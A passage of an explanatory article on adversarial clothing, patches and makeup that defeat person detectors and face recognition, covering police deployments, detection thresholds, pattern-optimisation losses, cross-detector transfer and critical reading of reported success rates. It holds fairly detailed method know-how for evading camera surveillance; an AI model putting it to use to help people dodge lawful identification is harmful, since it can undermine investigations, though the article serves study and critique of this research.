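# Adversarial clothing, makeup and protest tactics against person detection and face recognition

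## How cameras detect people and identify faces

Adversarial clothing, makeup and related tactics make automated camera systems fail while the person stays in plain view. Some use printed patterns that a computer has calculated in advance, and others use face paint, masks, lasers or infrared lamps. They target two technologies. Person detection finds human figures in an image and draws a box around each. Face recognition turns a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists to identify the person. Both are now relevant to protests. According to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), London police first used live face recognition at a demonstration in May 2026, during an anti-immigration march. In October 2026, The Indian Express examined an actor's advice that Indian protesters draw extra eyes and lips on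 their faces.

What such a tactic achieves depends on the step at which it interferes, so it helps to follow one image through the system.

### From the lens to a box around a person

A camera turns light into a grid of pixels. Most surveillance cameras use visible light, and some night-time installations add a thermal camera. Blinding the sensor ruins the recording and any software analysis that follows, while a tactic that fools only the software leaves the picture intact for human viewers.

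The person detector comes next. It is a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training examples instead of hand-written rules, and for each frame it produces a large number of candidate boxes. Each box carries a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several candidates usually cover the same person, so the software has to prune them. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, set out the usual order: the software first discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold, then removes duplicates among the rest. To find duplicates it measures box overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):

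IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

If two boxes each measure 100 by 200 pixels and one is shifted sideways by half its width, they share 10,000 pixels and together cover 30,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is one third. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and separate boxes have an IoU of 0. When two boxes overlap by more than a set amount, non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the higher confidence score and deletes the other. Some newer detectors can skip this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) documents a recent member of the widely used YOLO family of fast detectors. It describes one output that gives at most 300 boxes per image without suppression, and another that still uses suppression and is typically slightly more accurate.

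Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a woman in a plain coat a score of 0.9. She changes into a coat with an adversarial pattern, and the score drops to 0.4. The software discards her box at the first step and reports nobody there. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) used a threshold of 0.3 in its experiments, and at that setting her score of 0.4 would still count as a detection.

To hide her, the pattern has to push the score of every candidate box on her body below the threshold. With the plain coat, suppression may have deleted a second box with a score of 0.7 because it overlapped the higher-scoring one. If the pattern lowers the best box's score to 0.4 but the second box's score only to 0.6, the second box survives and the system still reports her.

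A person the detector misses triggers no alarm and is not included in a head count. A camera that records continuously still captures them, but one that starts recording only when the detector finds somebody may not.

Surveillance systems also link boxes from frame to frame, which engineers call tracking. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in a preprint survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that hiding someone in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers the identity later. A rough calculation supports this. If each frame were an independent trial, a pattern that works in 90% of frames would have a 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, chance of hiding its wearer through all 25 frames of one second of video. The true figure is probably higher because neighbouring frames resemble each other, but a 90% success rate per frame does not mean a 90% chance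 of staying hidden for the whole second. Tracking can also fail by attaching one person's path to another person, in which case the system has a box in every frame but the wrong history for the person in it.

### From a face to a name

Face recognition can start from the face directly, without a person detector. A shirt that hides its wearer from person detection therefore may not prevent face recognition.

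British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on the railways, describes the process step by step. The system works within a "zone of recognition", which is smaller than the camera's field of view because faces have to be large and sharp enough. Current systems typically need between 20 and 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and an ordinary two-megapixel camera can achieve this for at most three or four people side by side. Once the software has found a face of good enough quality, it prepares the image. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists noise removal, alignment (bringing the face into a standard position) and normalisation as preparation steps. The recognition model then turns the prepared face into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it,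 which police documents call a biometric template.

If the software never detects a face, it has nothing to compare. It can also detect a face but fail to identify it because the embedding matches nobody. According to The Indian Express, makeup may cause this second kind of failure by changing the numbers in the embedding enough to prevent a match without stopping detection.

The comparison itself is simple. The police load a watchlist, a set of images of people they are looking for, and the software computes a similarity score between the passing face and each face on the list. In research the usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is

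cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

Real embeddings are long, but two numbers are enough to show the idea. Let the watchlist image of a wanted man be (1, 0) and his bare face on the day (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so the score is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Makeup moves his embedding to about (0.62, 0.78), and the score falls to 0.62. Whether this helps him depends on the match threshold. London's Metropolitan Police treated scores above 0.64 as a likely match, Biometric Update reported in an article on the force's 2024 deployments, and under that setting he walks past. At 0.6, the default in tests by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, he sets off an alert. (Commercial systems may calculate their scores differently, but a threshold works in the same way on any scale.)

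Operators could lower the threshold to catch more disguised faces, but this would cause more false alerts. The laboratory's tests suggested about one false alert per 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.6, according to Biometric Update. The force claimed a false alert rate of 0.0003% across more than three million faces scanned in live use, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

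British Transport Police plans to publish its counts of alerts and false alerts after a real deployment, but neither count would include a wanted person the system missed, such as someone whose disguise worked. The force can measure misses only by putting volunteers on a test watchlist and sending them past the camera. If each of ten volunteers walks through once and the system flags nine, the true recognition rate is 90%. A miss doesn't prove that anyone tried to cause it. The policy lists a head covering, a cigarette and a downward glance among the things that affect performance, and the system can also miss more true matches in a crowded scene.

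When the software raises an alert, an officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. British Transport Police rule out any action on an alert alone. This review can catch false alerts but not missed matches, because nobody reviews a match that the software didn't flag.

According to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, the system blurs the faces of people who are not on the watchlist and deletes their biometric data at once. British Transport Police delete the biometric template immediately if there is no alert, but keep ordinary video from the same cameras for up to 31 days. All UK police forces also routinely search still images for faces after the event, according to a document published by UK Parliament, so someone who evades recognition in the street may still be identified later.

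### What an attacker changes, and what an attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs on it. In a digital attack the attacker edits the pixels after the camera has captured them. A physical attack changes the scene before capture, which is the only option for a person walking past somebody else's camera. Wang and colleagues write the result as

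*x*_adv = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *p*

where *x* is the original image, *p* the pattern, and *M* a mask that equals 1 where the pattern sits and 0 everywhere else. The attacker has a computer search for a *p* that lowers the score, and controls nothing outside the mask. Even inside it control is loose. The lens and the image sensor distort the printed pattern, and so do changes in distance, angle and light, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, point out.

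In one test, a patch's pattern did more to hide faces from a detector than simply covering part of the face. For *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) digitally pasted patches onto faces in a standard collection of photographs and set a very demanding detection threshold of 0.99. Without a patch, their detector found 73.4% of the faces in the easiest part of the collection. A patch of random noise cut this to 54.9%, and after a computer optimised the noise, the detector found only 2.7%. Without the random patch for comparison, the optimised pattern would have seemed responsible for the whole drop, including the 18.5 percentage points that random noise also achieved.

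The optimised patch unintentionally looked like a face, and the detector drew boxes around it. It would not have worked for someone who wanted no face detections in the picture at all. The researchers then computed patches that avoided this problem, and the best of them left 20.6% of the real faces detectable.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the pattern. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of these and can at most submit images and observe the output. Cao and colleagues note that repeated queries are costly and can raise alarms. The alternative is to compute the pattern on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target. A person who wears a patterned jumper past a police camera normally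 has even less information than the black-box attacker in research papers, because police do not show passers-by their scores. White-box results are best read as an upper limit on what such a person can expect.

Attacks on face recognition also differ in their goal. Dodging means avoiding recognition as oneself, and impersonation means passing as a particular other person. In the example above, the dodger only has to push the score against his own stored image below the threshold, wherever else his embedding lands. An impersonator has a narrower goal, because he has to bring his embedding close to one chosen target. Raising the threshold therefore makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Dodging matters to people who want to avoid a watchlist match, and impersonating someone on a police watchlist would lead to questioning by an officer. Impersonation matters for phone unlocking and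 access to buildings or bank accounts.

### Why success rates do not line up

Papers on person detectors mostly report average precision (AP), which measures a detector's performance across all score thresholds. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of people in the images that it finds. A box usually counts as right if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The evaluator ranks all boxes by score and computes precision and recall at each step down the list. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

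Suppose an image shows two people, and a detector gives a correct box a score of 0.9, a wrong box 0.8 and a correct box around the second person 0.7. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is ½. After the third, precision is ⅔ and recall is 1. AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 83%. If an attack lowers every score by 0.5, no box reaches a threshold of 0.5, so the detector reports neither person. AP is still 83% if the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes, because the ranking has not changed. Yang and colleagues rejected AP as a measure of attacks for this reason. They also noted that a patch that attracts false boxes lowers AP even when the detector still finds every face.

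The strictness of the overlap test also varies. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than using 0.5 alone.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which objects are counted. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) counts only objects that the detector found before the attack. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) uses a "disappearance rate" over all true objects, including those that the detector would have missed without the attack. If a detector normally finds 80 of 100 people and a patch reduces this to 40 of the same 80, the success rate is 50% by the first method and 60% by the second.

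Other papers count images instead of people. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* does this and also limits the area of the patch. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites a definition under which an attack succeeds only if it removes every box in the image.

Cao and colleagues argue that AP and the usual ASR both overstate success. If the detector draws a box around only the upper 40% of a pedestrian, the IoU is 0.4 and the evaluation records a miss, although a car would still brake. Their measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR), counts a success only if no predicted box touches the person. They scored the same patches in all three ways, treating the detector's output on the unpatched image as the truth. A patch computed on the detector YOLOv2 and tested on its successor YOLOv3 had an ASR of 52.28% but a PASR of 36.16%, and left a mean AP (mAP,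 the average over object classes) of 32.22%. One could fairly say either that this patch removed two thirds of the detector's accuracy or that it hid the person completely in about a third of the images.

PASR is also lenient in one respect, because it counts an image as a success if any one person in it disappears, so group scenes offer several chances. A patch computed on YOLOv3 and tested on Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, scored 47.77% on PASR and 42.35% on ASR, even though PASR is supposed to be the stricter measure. Converting one measure into another with a rule of thumb is therefore a mistake, as is ranking a shirt from one paper above a shirt from another because its percentage is larger. The comparison is sound only if both shirts were tested on the same detector and images, with the same threshold and the same way of counting.

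## Patches and clothing that hide a person from a detector

The patterns on adversarial clothing come from an automated search run against the detector. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) applied such a search to people and printed the resulting pattern on a square of cardboard. People's clothes, builds and poses differ, so their appearance varies far more than that of the stop signs used in earlier attacks. Other researchers have since put such patterns on shirts and then whole outfits, but the search has changed little.

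### How the computer finds a pattern

Thys and colleagues had full access to their target, the detector YOLOv2, so theirs was a white-box attack. The search runs in a loop:

1. Run the detector over a collection of photographs and note where it finds people.
2. Paste the current pattern, which starts as random colours, onto each person, with small random changes in size, tilt and brightness.
3. Feed the edited photographs to the detector and read its scores.
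4. Work out how each pixel of the pattern would have to change for the scores to fall, change it slightly, and return to step 2.

The detector stays the same throughout. It supplies the boxes in step 1, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand. An attacker could use footage from the place where he wants to avoid detection. Thys and colleagues expected such a pattern to work better there than a general one, but they did not test this.

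Step 4 needs a single number to push down, which engineers call the loss. Here it has three parts:

*L* = *L*_obj + β · *L*_tv + α · *L*_nps

The first part, *L*_obj, is the highest detection score that any box in the picture still has. The other two parts make the pattern suitable for printing and filming, and the researchers set their weights, α and β, by experiment. If the weights are too large, the search returns a smooth, printable pattern that does not hide anyone.

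*L*_tv is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

*L*_tv = Σ √((*p*_i,j − *p*_i+1,j)² + (*p*_i,j − *p*_i,j+1)²)

In a row of four grey values, the differences between neighbours add up to 3 for 0, 1, 0, 1 but only 1 for 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1. The search therefore tends to produce gradual transitions, which helps because a camera a few metres away blurs fine speckle. The non-printability score, *L*_nps, adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour a printer can produce, so a pixel in a printable colour adds nothing.

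YOLOv2 gives each candidate box an objectness score, for how likely the box is to contain any object, and a class score for each kind of object. Thys and colleagues tried patches designed to lower the objectness score, the class score, or the product of the two. They pasted the patches digitally onto test photographs and counted how many of the original detections remained at a threshold of 0.4. A patch of random noise left 87.14%. Attacking the class score left 77.58%, which is little better than noise, attacking the product left 39.31%, and attacking objectness alone left 26.46%. One patch that took the class score into account came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector's "teddy bear" class seemed to overpower "person".

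The random changes in step 2 are there because nobody can hold a printed pattern in exactly the position the computer assumed. Instead of the score in one ideal picture, the search lowers the average score over many pictures *x* and many random changes *t*:

minimise over *p*: average over *x* and *t* of *L*_obj(*x*, *t*(*p*))

Researchers call this averaging method expectation over transformation (EoT). Suppose one pattern lowers the score to 0.1 when the wearer holds it straight but leaves it at 0.8 under two slight tilts, for an average of 0.57. A second pattern scores 0.3 in all three positions, so the search selects it. At a threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides the wearer in all three positions, while the first works only when held straight.

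Optimizing a pattern under simulated changes prepares it only for those changes. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees each way and varied its size, noise, brightness and contrast. They did not bend it or simulate a person turning sideways.

### From a cardboard square to camouflage clothing

The printed board measured about 40 by 40 cm. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and judged that it worked quite well, but gave no success rate for the footage. Its position mattered, because they had always placed the pattern at the centre of the body while optimising it.

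A shirt wrinkles, and cardboard doesn't. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a pattern made with the cardboard method on a T-shirt and found that it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames. To learn how cloth deforms, they printed a checkerboard on another shirt, filmed people moving in it and followed the corners of the squares from frame to frame. From these points they calculated a thin plate spline, a smooth warp that carries each marked point to its new position and bends the area in between to fit. A pixel at (*x*, *y*) moves sideways by

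Δ = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y* + Σ *c*_i · *r*_i² log(*r*_i)

where *r*_i is its distance from the *i*-th marked point. The first three terms shift and stretch the pattern as a whole, and the sum adds the local wrinkles. A second equation of the same form gives the vertical movement. Xu and colleagues added such warps to the random changes in the loop. They also replaced the printability term with a formula fitted to 960 pairs of colours, each pair showing a colour on screen and the same colour on a printed shirt.

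The new shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames (64% indoors and 47% outdoors). A version without the wrinkle model reached 37%. In the digital trials, a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found the companion in ordinary clothes. This made the test stricter by excluding frames where the detector would have missed everybody. However, the detection threshold of 0.7 made success easier.

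A camera viewing a person from the side sees only a strip of a patch printed on the chest. Covering the shirt with copies of the patch helps only partly, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies and may not see a complete one. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdvTexture, a method for designing cloth on which every part of the pattern is meant to fool the detector. It optimises a small unit that repeats like wallpaper, with its right edge continuing into its left and its bottom into its top. The optimisation samples random sections of the repeating pattern and lowers the detector's score for each, so the result does not depend on where a tailor cuts the cloth. The researchers made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the cloth.

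These clothes hid people from more angles but looked very odd. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, started from camouflage prints, which many people already wear. Their method, AdvCaT, scatters coloured points over the cloth instead of choosing every pixel freely. The closer a pixel is to a colour's points, the more likely it is to take that colour. This produces blotches in a few fixed colours, which still look like camouflage when the points are moved and the blotches change.

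AdvCaT also brought in three-dimensional models of people in T-shirts and trousers. The computer renders them from all sides and returns more often to the angles at which the detector is still confident. Seams caused trouble here. The front and back of a shirt meet at the wearer's side, but on the flat sewing pattern they lie far apart, so a simple stretch of the flat pattern can put colour from the back on the sleeves. The researchers therefore applied the stretch on a second map that keeps neighbouring points together, and went back to the sewing pattern for printing. In a survey, people rated the clothes nearly as natural as everyday ones. (*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) later showed that one outfit could also defeat several defences.)

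The simulation still left out the camera. A camera's processor removes noise and adjusts colours before the picture is stored, and it does so differently from model to model. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection* that earlier attacks were unstable and hard to reproduce because they ignored this step. They trained a network to imitate the processing and then ran two searches against each other. One adjusts the patch to hide the person, and the other adjusts the imitation camera's settings to make the person detectable again. The resulting patch should depend less on any one camera. Their Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP) hid people from detection in tests with two cameras and four smartphones.

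### Clothing from 2025 and 2026

All of these methods lower the score one picture at a time, although a person who walks past a camera has to stay hidden for many frames in a row. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimised a shirt, trousers and a hat over whole simulated walks. They started from photographs of real garments, reduced each to six printable colours, and used a cloth simulator to make the fabric swing and crease, with stiffness and weight varying from one walk to the next. The loss for a walk is a weighted sum over its frames:

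*L*_seq = Σ *w*_t · *L*_t, with *w*_t = exp(2*L*_t) ÷ Σ exp(2*L*_k)

Frames with higher detection scores get more weight. In a walk of two frames with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets 83% of the weight. The loss is then 0.77, where a plain average would give 0.5, so lowering the first frame's score reduces the loss more than lowering the second's by the same amount.

In the physical test, with a camera 2.5 to 3 m above the ground, the outfit hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv3 in 86.2% of frames. But only 39.6% of the roughly three-second videos had no detections at all. The paper's supplement describes 48 videos for each version of the outfit, so 39.6% is 19 videos. With so few videos, the true rate for this set-up could be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over a half.

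The wearer stayed hidden throughout some walks but was detected many times in others. The share of hidden frames can also differ widely from the share of fully hidden videos. When Zhou and colleagues optimised the same outfit frame by frame, it still hid the wearer in 71.3% of frames but throughout only 4.2% of videos, or 2 out of 48. Without the hat, the share of fully hidden videos was 12.5%, which suggests that the detector relies heavily on the head.

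It is harder to tell how much the pattern itself contributed to this success, because the result tables don't include ordinary clothes. The simulated cameras pointed down at angles between 40 and 70 degrees, and a detector may miss people from steep angles whatever they wear. All four rival patterns in the comparison scored better at 70 degrees than at 40. The weakest rose from 7.3% to 52.5%, and the viewpoint probably accounts for part of that increase.

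A loud pattern attracts human attention even when it defeats the software. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until its wearer switches it on. The black is a dye that turns clear at around 30 °C. Below it lies the adversarial pattern, and below that are heating pads about a millimetre thick. The pattern starts to show after 30 seconds and is complete within 50. The warm pads also show up as shapes on the body in thermal images, so the shirt attacks infrared detectors too. To design the pattern, a computer first searches for the outline that makes an infrared detector miss the most people, then optimises the colours inside it against a visible-light detector. In very hot weather the dye would presumably turn clear without the heating and expose the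 pattern.

In their abstract, Long and colleagues claim a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings, but they give no count of frames or wearers, and their physical results consist of example pictures. In digital tests on visible-light photographs, the pattern succeeded in 54.4% of cases against YOLOv3 and 38.4% against DETR, a detector with a newer design. In digital tests on one set of infrared images, it succeeded in 80.2% to 88.6% of cases. Printed patterns usually do worse than digital ones. The adversarial T-shirt's success rate, for example, fell from 74% to 57%. A physical rate above 80% in visible light would therefore be surprising. Long and colleagues do not explain the figure, which may include the infrared results.

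*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) returned to camouflage, with a method that designs a set of 76 small tiles and chooses one for each square of a grid covering the shirt and trousers. Extra terms in the loss make neighbouring tiles match at the edges and stop the search from using the same few tiles everywhere. The method then renders the pattern on a digital human figure at various distances and angles, in front of street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and night.

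The abstract of *AdvTiles* gives an average attack success rate of 86.2% "across multiple detectors". The identical figure for the walking outfit is a separate result, based on frames of real video. The average in the abstract appears to be a digital result, since the abstract turns to real garments only afterwards. The paper doesn't specify which tests the average covers, and neither of its results tables yields it. The most likely source is a set of tests in which the researchers tried patterns computed on each of ten detectors against all ten. Even then, the average could cover all of those tests or only the ones where a pattern was tested on the detector it was made for, in which case it wouldn't show how well the patterns work against an unknown detector.

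Against the detector YOLOv5, AdvTiles reached 97.5% in digital tests and AdvCaT 73.6%. When the researchers repeated earlier patterns over the whole garment, AdvTexture reached 96.9% and a recent patch called AdvReal 97.2%. AdvTiles is therefore barely stronger than these two, and its advantage is that it looks like ordinary camouflage. The earlier patterns did much worse in the comparison by distance and angle, but there the researchers used versions that did not cover the whole garment.

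Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary camouflage, with no computer optimisation. The detector missed the digital figure wearing it in 49.3% of views from one side. In their physical test, ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, while the success rate of AdvTiles stayed above 90% at most angles around the wearer. One explanation is that detectors recognise the digital figure less reliably than a real person, which would inflate the digital success rates of every pattern in the study.

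Older garments score very differently depending on who tests them. AdvCaT scored 40.8% in Zhou and colleagues' simulated walks, which used steep camera angles, and 73.6% in Wang and colleagues' digital tests. AdvTexture scored 80.7% in the simulated walks and either 39.1% or 96.9% in the digital tests, depending on how much of the clothing it covered. New methods nearly always score best in such comparisons, which their own inventors design.

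### What the physical tests covered

The shortest test distances are in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* by Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026). Their TriPatch lowers the detector's confidence, pushes its boxes out of place and is meant to disturb non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes. The formula for this last part rewards boxes for overlapping less, which is odd because suppression then deletes fewer of them. The term may still help because it also rewards lower scores. Volunteers wore a printed 24 by 24 cm patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The researchers describe these distances as near, medium and far range for surveillance.

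For most surveillance cameras, 1.5 m is very close. If a camera hangs 2.5 m above the floor and the patch sits on the chest at 1.3 m, they are at least 1.2 m apart, so the test distances of 0.5 and 1 m cannot occur. At 1.5 m, the wearer stands less than a metre from the point below the camera, which views the patch from about 53 degrees above horizontal. Yan and colleagues varied only the sideways angle. Their test therefore fits a doorbell or laptop camera better than one on a station ceiling.

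The other physical tests went further, though the papers often leave out basic facts about them:

| Design | Wearers | Distance | Viewing angle | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial T-shirt, Xu and colleagues | several, number not given | works well up to 4 m | works well up to 20° | 24 videos, plus extra tests |
| AdvTexture, Hu and colleagues | 3 | mostly 2 m | full circle, camera at 1.38 m | 192 frames per garment |
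| Walking outfit, Zhou and colleagues | not given | 3 m at the start | full circle, camera at 2.5 to 3 m | 48 videos of about 3 seconds |
| Heat-activated shirt, Long and colleagues | not given | up to 30 m | up to 35° | example pictures from videos |
| AdvTiles, Wang and colleagues | not given | not given | full circle | not given |
| TriPatch, Yan and colleagues | not given | 0.5 to 1.5 m | 30° to either side | 20 trials per setting |

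Most patterns become less effective with distance. In digital tests of AdvTiles, the success rate was 95.9% at 3 m and 93.0% at 6 m, then fell to 71.8% at 7.5 m and 60.8% at 9 m. The rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% at 3 m to 32.2% at 9 m, since a small figure is harder to detect in any clothes. The optimised pattern's advantage over random camouflage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. In the same tests, the success rate of the pattern by Thys and colleagues rose from 1.4% at 3 m to 28.1% at 9 m, but it did worse than random camouflage at every distance. With the adversarial T-shirt, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly beyond 7 m.

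The heat-activated shirt's 30 m range is not necessarily a great advance over this, because the pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, which varies with the camera as well as the distance. With a lens that covers 60 degrees from side to side, a pattern 40 cm across fills about 16 pixels at 9 m in an image 416 pixels wide, the size that Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used. In a high-definition image 1,920 pixels wide, the same pattern fills about 22 pixels at 30 m. A higher-resolution camera can therefore make the pattern work from further away, provided that the software doesn't shrink the image before detecting people, but it also gives the detector more detail of the wearer's head and legs.

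Viewing angle sets a tighter limit for a print on the chest. The T-shirt's success rate fell sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern had turned out of view, and the heat-activated shirt kept working to about 35 degrees. Clothes with a pattern all over solve this problem for a camera that circles the wearer at chest height. The solution may not extend to an overhead camera, which sees mostly the head and shoulders. Wang and colleagues tested vertical angles only up to 30 degrees, at which AdvTiles still reached 88.9% in digital tests. Only Zhou and colleagues, who found that the hat made a large difference, tested angles of 40 degrees or more.

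Xu and colleagues also found that their shirt worked in 63% of frames when the wearer ran on the spot and 53% when he crouched, but only 32% when he sat, because sitting hid part of the print. A busy background mattered less, with rates of 73% in an office with people moving about, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crowded crossroads. These scenes had other people in them, but the pattern mostly stayed visible. The attack could fail when the wearer covered a large part of the print with a hand, and in a dense march the people in front would cover much of a shirt.

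Only the AdvTexture study gives the number of wearers, two men and a woman aged 21 to 26. Its 192 frames per garment consist of 64 of each person. More frames of the same people make the average look steadier, but they don't show whether the clothes would work on somebody older, heavier or much shorter.

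## Why a pattern made for one detector can fool another

Someone who wears an adversarial shirt in public rarely knows which detector the camera uses, so the pattern has to be designed against a surrogate model. It helps the wearer only if it also fools the camera's detector.

A patch made for one research detector often fools others, but its effect on them can vary with the detector it was made for. In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) computed a patch using only YOLOv2, pasted it digitally onto photographs of pedestrians and ran seven other detectors on them. With each detector's output on the clean photographs taken as 100%, the seven had an average precision (AP) of 9.16% on average when the patch was added. A plain grey patch left them with between 62% and 82%. When the researchers used the same method to compute a patch on the small detector YOLOv3-tiny, the other detectors'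 AP was 47.93%.

### What detectors have in common

One explanation is that public detectors are trained on the same photographs, usually from MS-COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday scenes. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, summarises work by Staff and colleagues, who attacked detectors trained on separate sets of images. Their results suggest that an attack transfers better the more the training data of two models overlap. The 2024 study did not test this itself, since all 28 of its detectors were trained on MS-COCO. Shared training habits may also matter, because all 28 seemed sensitive to a plain patch of medium grey. Developers often fill the empty parts of training images with exactly this grey, and Bayer and colleagues suspect that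 this practice causes the sensitivity, though they did not test the idea.

Similar architecture may also help a pattern fool a second detector. Bayer and colleagues also summarise work by Alvarez and colleagues, which found that attacks on image classifiers (models that give a whole image one label) transferred better between comparable designs. Detectors show some of this tendency. In *AdvReal* (2025), a pattern computed on YOLOv2 succeeded in 77.92% of digital tests against its successor YOLOv3, 59.09% against Deformable DETR and 51.08% against Faster R-CNN. YOLO detectors predict boxes directly from the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain something, then examines each one. Deformable DETR is a transformer, a network that relates distant parts of the image to one another.

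Similar architecture cannot fully explain transfer, because a patch can transfer better from one detector to another than in the reverse direction. In the T-SEA experiments, the patch made for YOLOv2 reduced YOLOv3's average precision (AP) to 4.48%, but the patch made for YOLOv3 reduced YOLOv2's AP only to 31.02%. A patch made for Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv3's AP to 4.08%, lower than the 5.76% with YOLOv3's own patch.

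The remaining explanation is that detectors of all kinds rely on the same texture cues, such as edges, colour gradients and repeated shapes, and that a good pattern supplies misleading ones. The evidence for this is indirect. AdvReal includes heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to a detector's output. These regions lay across the torso and head without the pattern, but shifted to the patch when it was added. AdvReal also reports structures in its patterns that partly resemble limbs and body contours. However, the heatmaps don't show which property of a region matters. A direct test would be whether patterns transfer less well between detectors trained to ignore texture than between ordinary ones.

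Bayer and colleagues ran their 280 patches through a separate image classifier and plotted the resulting features in two dimensions. Patches made for the same family of detectors formed clusters, and the clusters far from the centre were less effective against detectors overall. This fits the idea that effective patterns share visual features. But the plotting method, t-SNE, preserves close neighbours much better than long distances, so a cluster's distance from the centre is weak evidence. The three explanations also overlap, since similar networks trained on the same photographs will probably learn the same textures.

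### Many surrogates, or one surrogate in many versions

A pattern can overfit its surrogate by exploiting quirks that no other detector has. Ensemble training counters this by computing one pattern against several detectors at once. The search lowers a weighted sum of their losses:

*L* = Σ α_m · *L*_m

where *L*_m is the loss on detector *m* and α_m its weight. A quirk of one detector lowers only one term, while a weakness that all of them share lowers every term.

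*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch computed on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested on a third, SSD. On MS-COCO photographs, the digital version of the patch reduced SSD's mean AP (mAP) to 32.08%. A plain grey patch reduced it to 56.89%, so covering part of the object already explains much of the damage. Two methods that used YOLOv5 alone, the cardboard-patch method of Thys and colleagues and T-SEA, reduced it to 37.47% and 40.06% respectively. Adding the second surrogate therefore lowered mAP by about 5 percentage points more than the best single-surrogate method, which here was the oldest.

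Their method also changes the weights during the search. It subtracts from each weight an amount proportional to that detector's loss, then rescales the weights, so a detector that still detects the person clearly counts for less. For example, if two detectors start with equal weights and have losses of 0.8 and 0.2, a step size of 0.1 changes their weights to about 0.47 and 0.53. This keeps a detector that is hard to fool from dominating the search, but it could also give that detector too little weight. The adjustment had little effect in practice, since removing it raised mAP by less than half a percentage point on each of the three detectors.

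The choice of detectors in the ensemble mattered more. An ensemble of YOLOv5 and SSD left YOLOv5 with a result of 33.09%, while an ensemble of Faster R-CNN and SSD left it with 28.15%. Adding SSD to the original pair lowered SSD's result only from 32.08% to 30.65%. Training against Faster R-CNN seems to work better against YOLOv5 than training against YOLOv5 itself, although the paper gives only one result for each ensemble, so chance may account for part of the difference.

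Ensembles need several suitable detectors and more computing time. T-SEA gets by with one, by treating the patch as if it were a model in training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to fit many photographs. A patch search adjusts a pattern to fit many photographs and a detector, so the detector becomes part of the training data. Huang and colleagues borrow a standard result about how well something trained on a sample works on new cases:

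error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((log *c* + log(1/σ)) ÷ *N*)

*N* is the number of training samples, *c* measures how complex the trained object can be, and σ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With *c* fixed, halving the second term takes four times as many samples. T-SEA increases *N* artificially and reduces *c*, in three ways:

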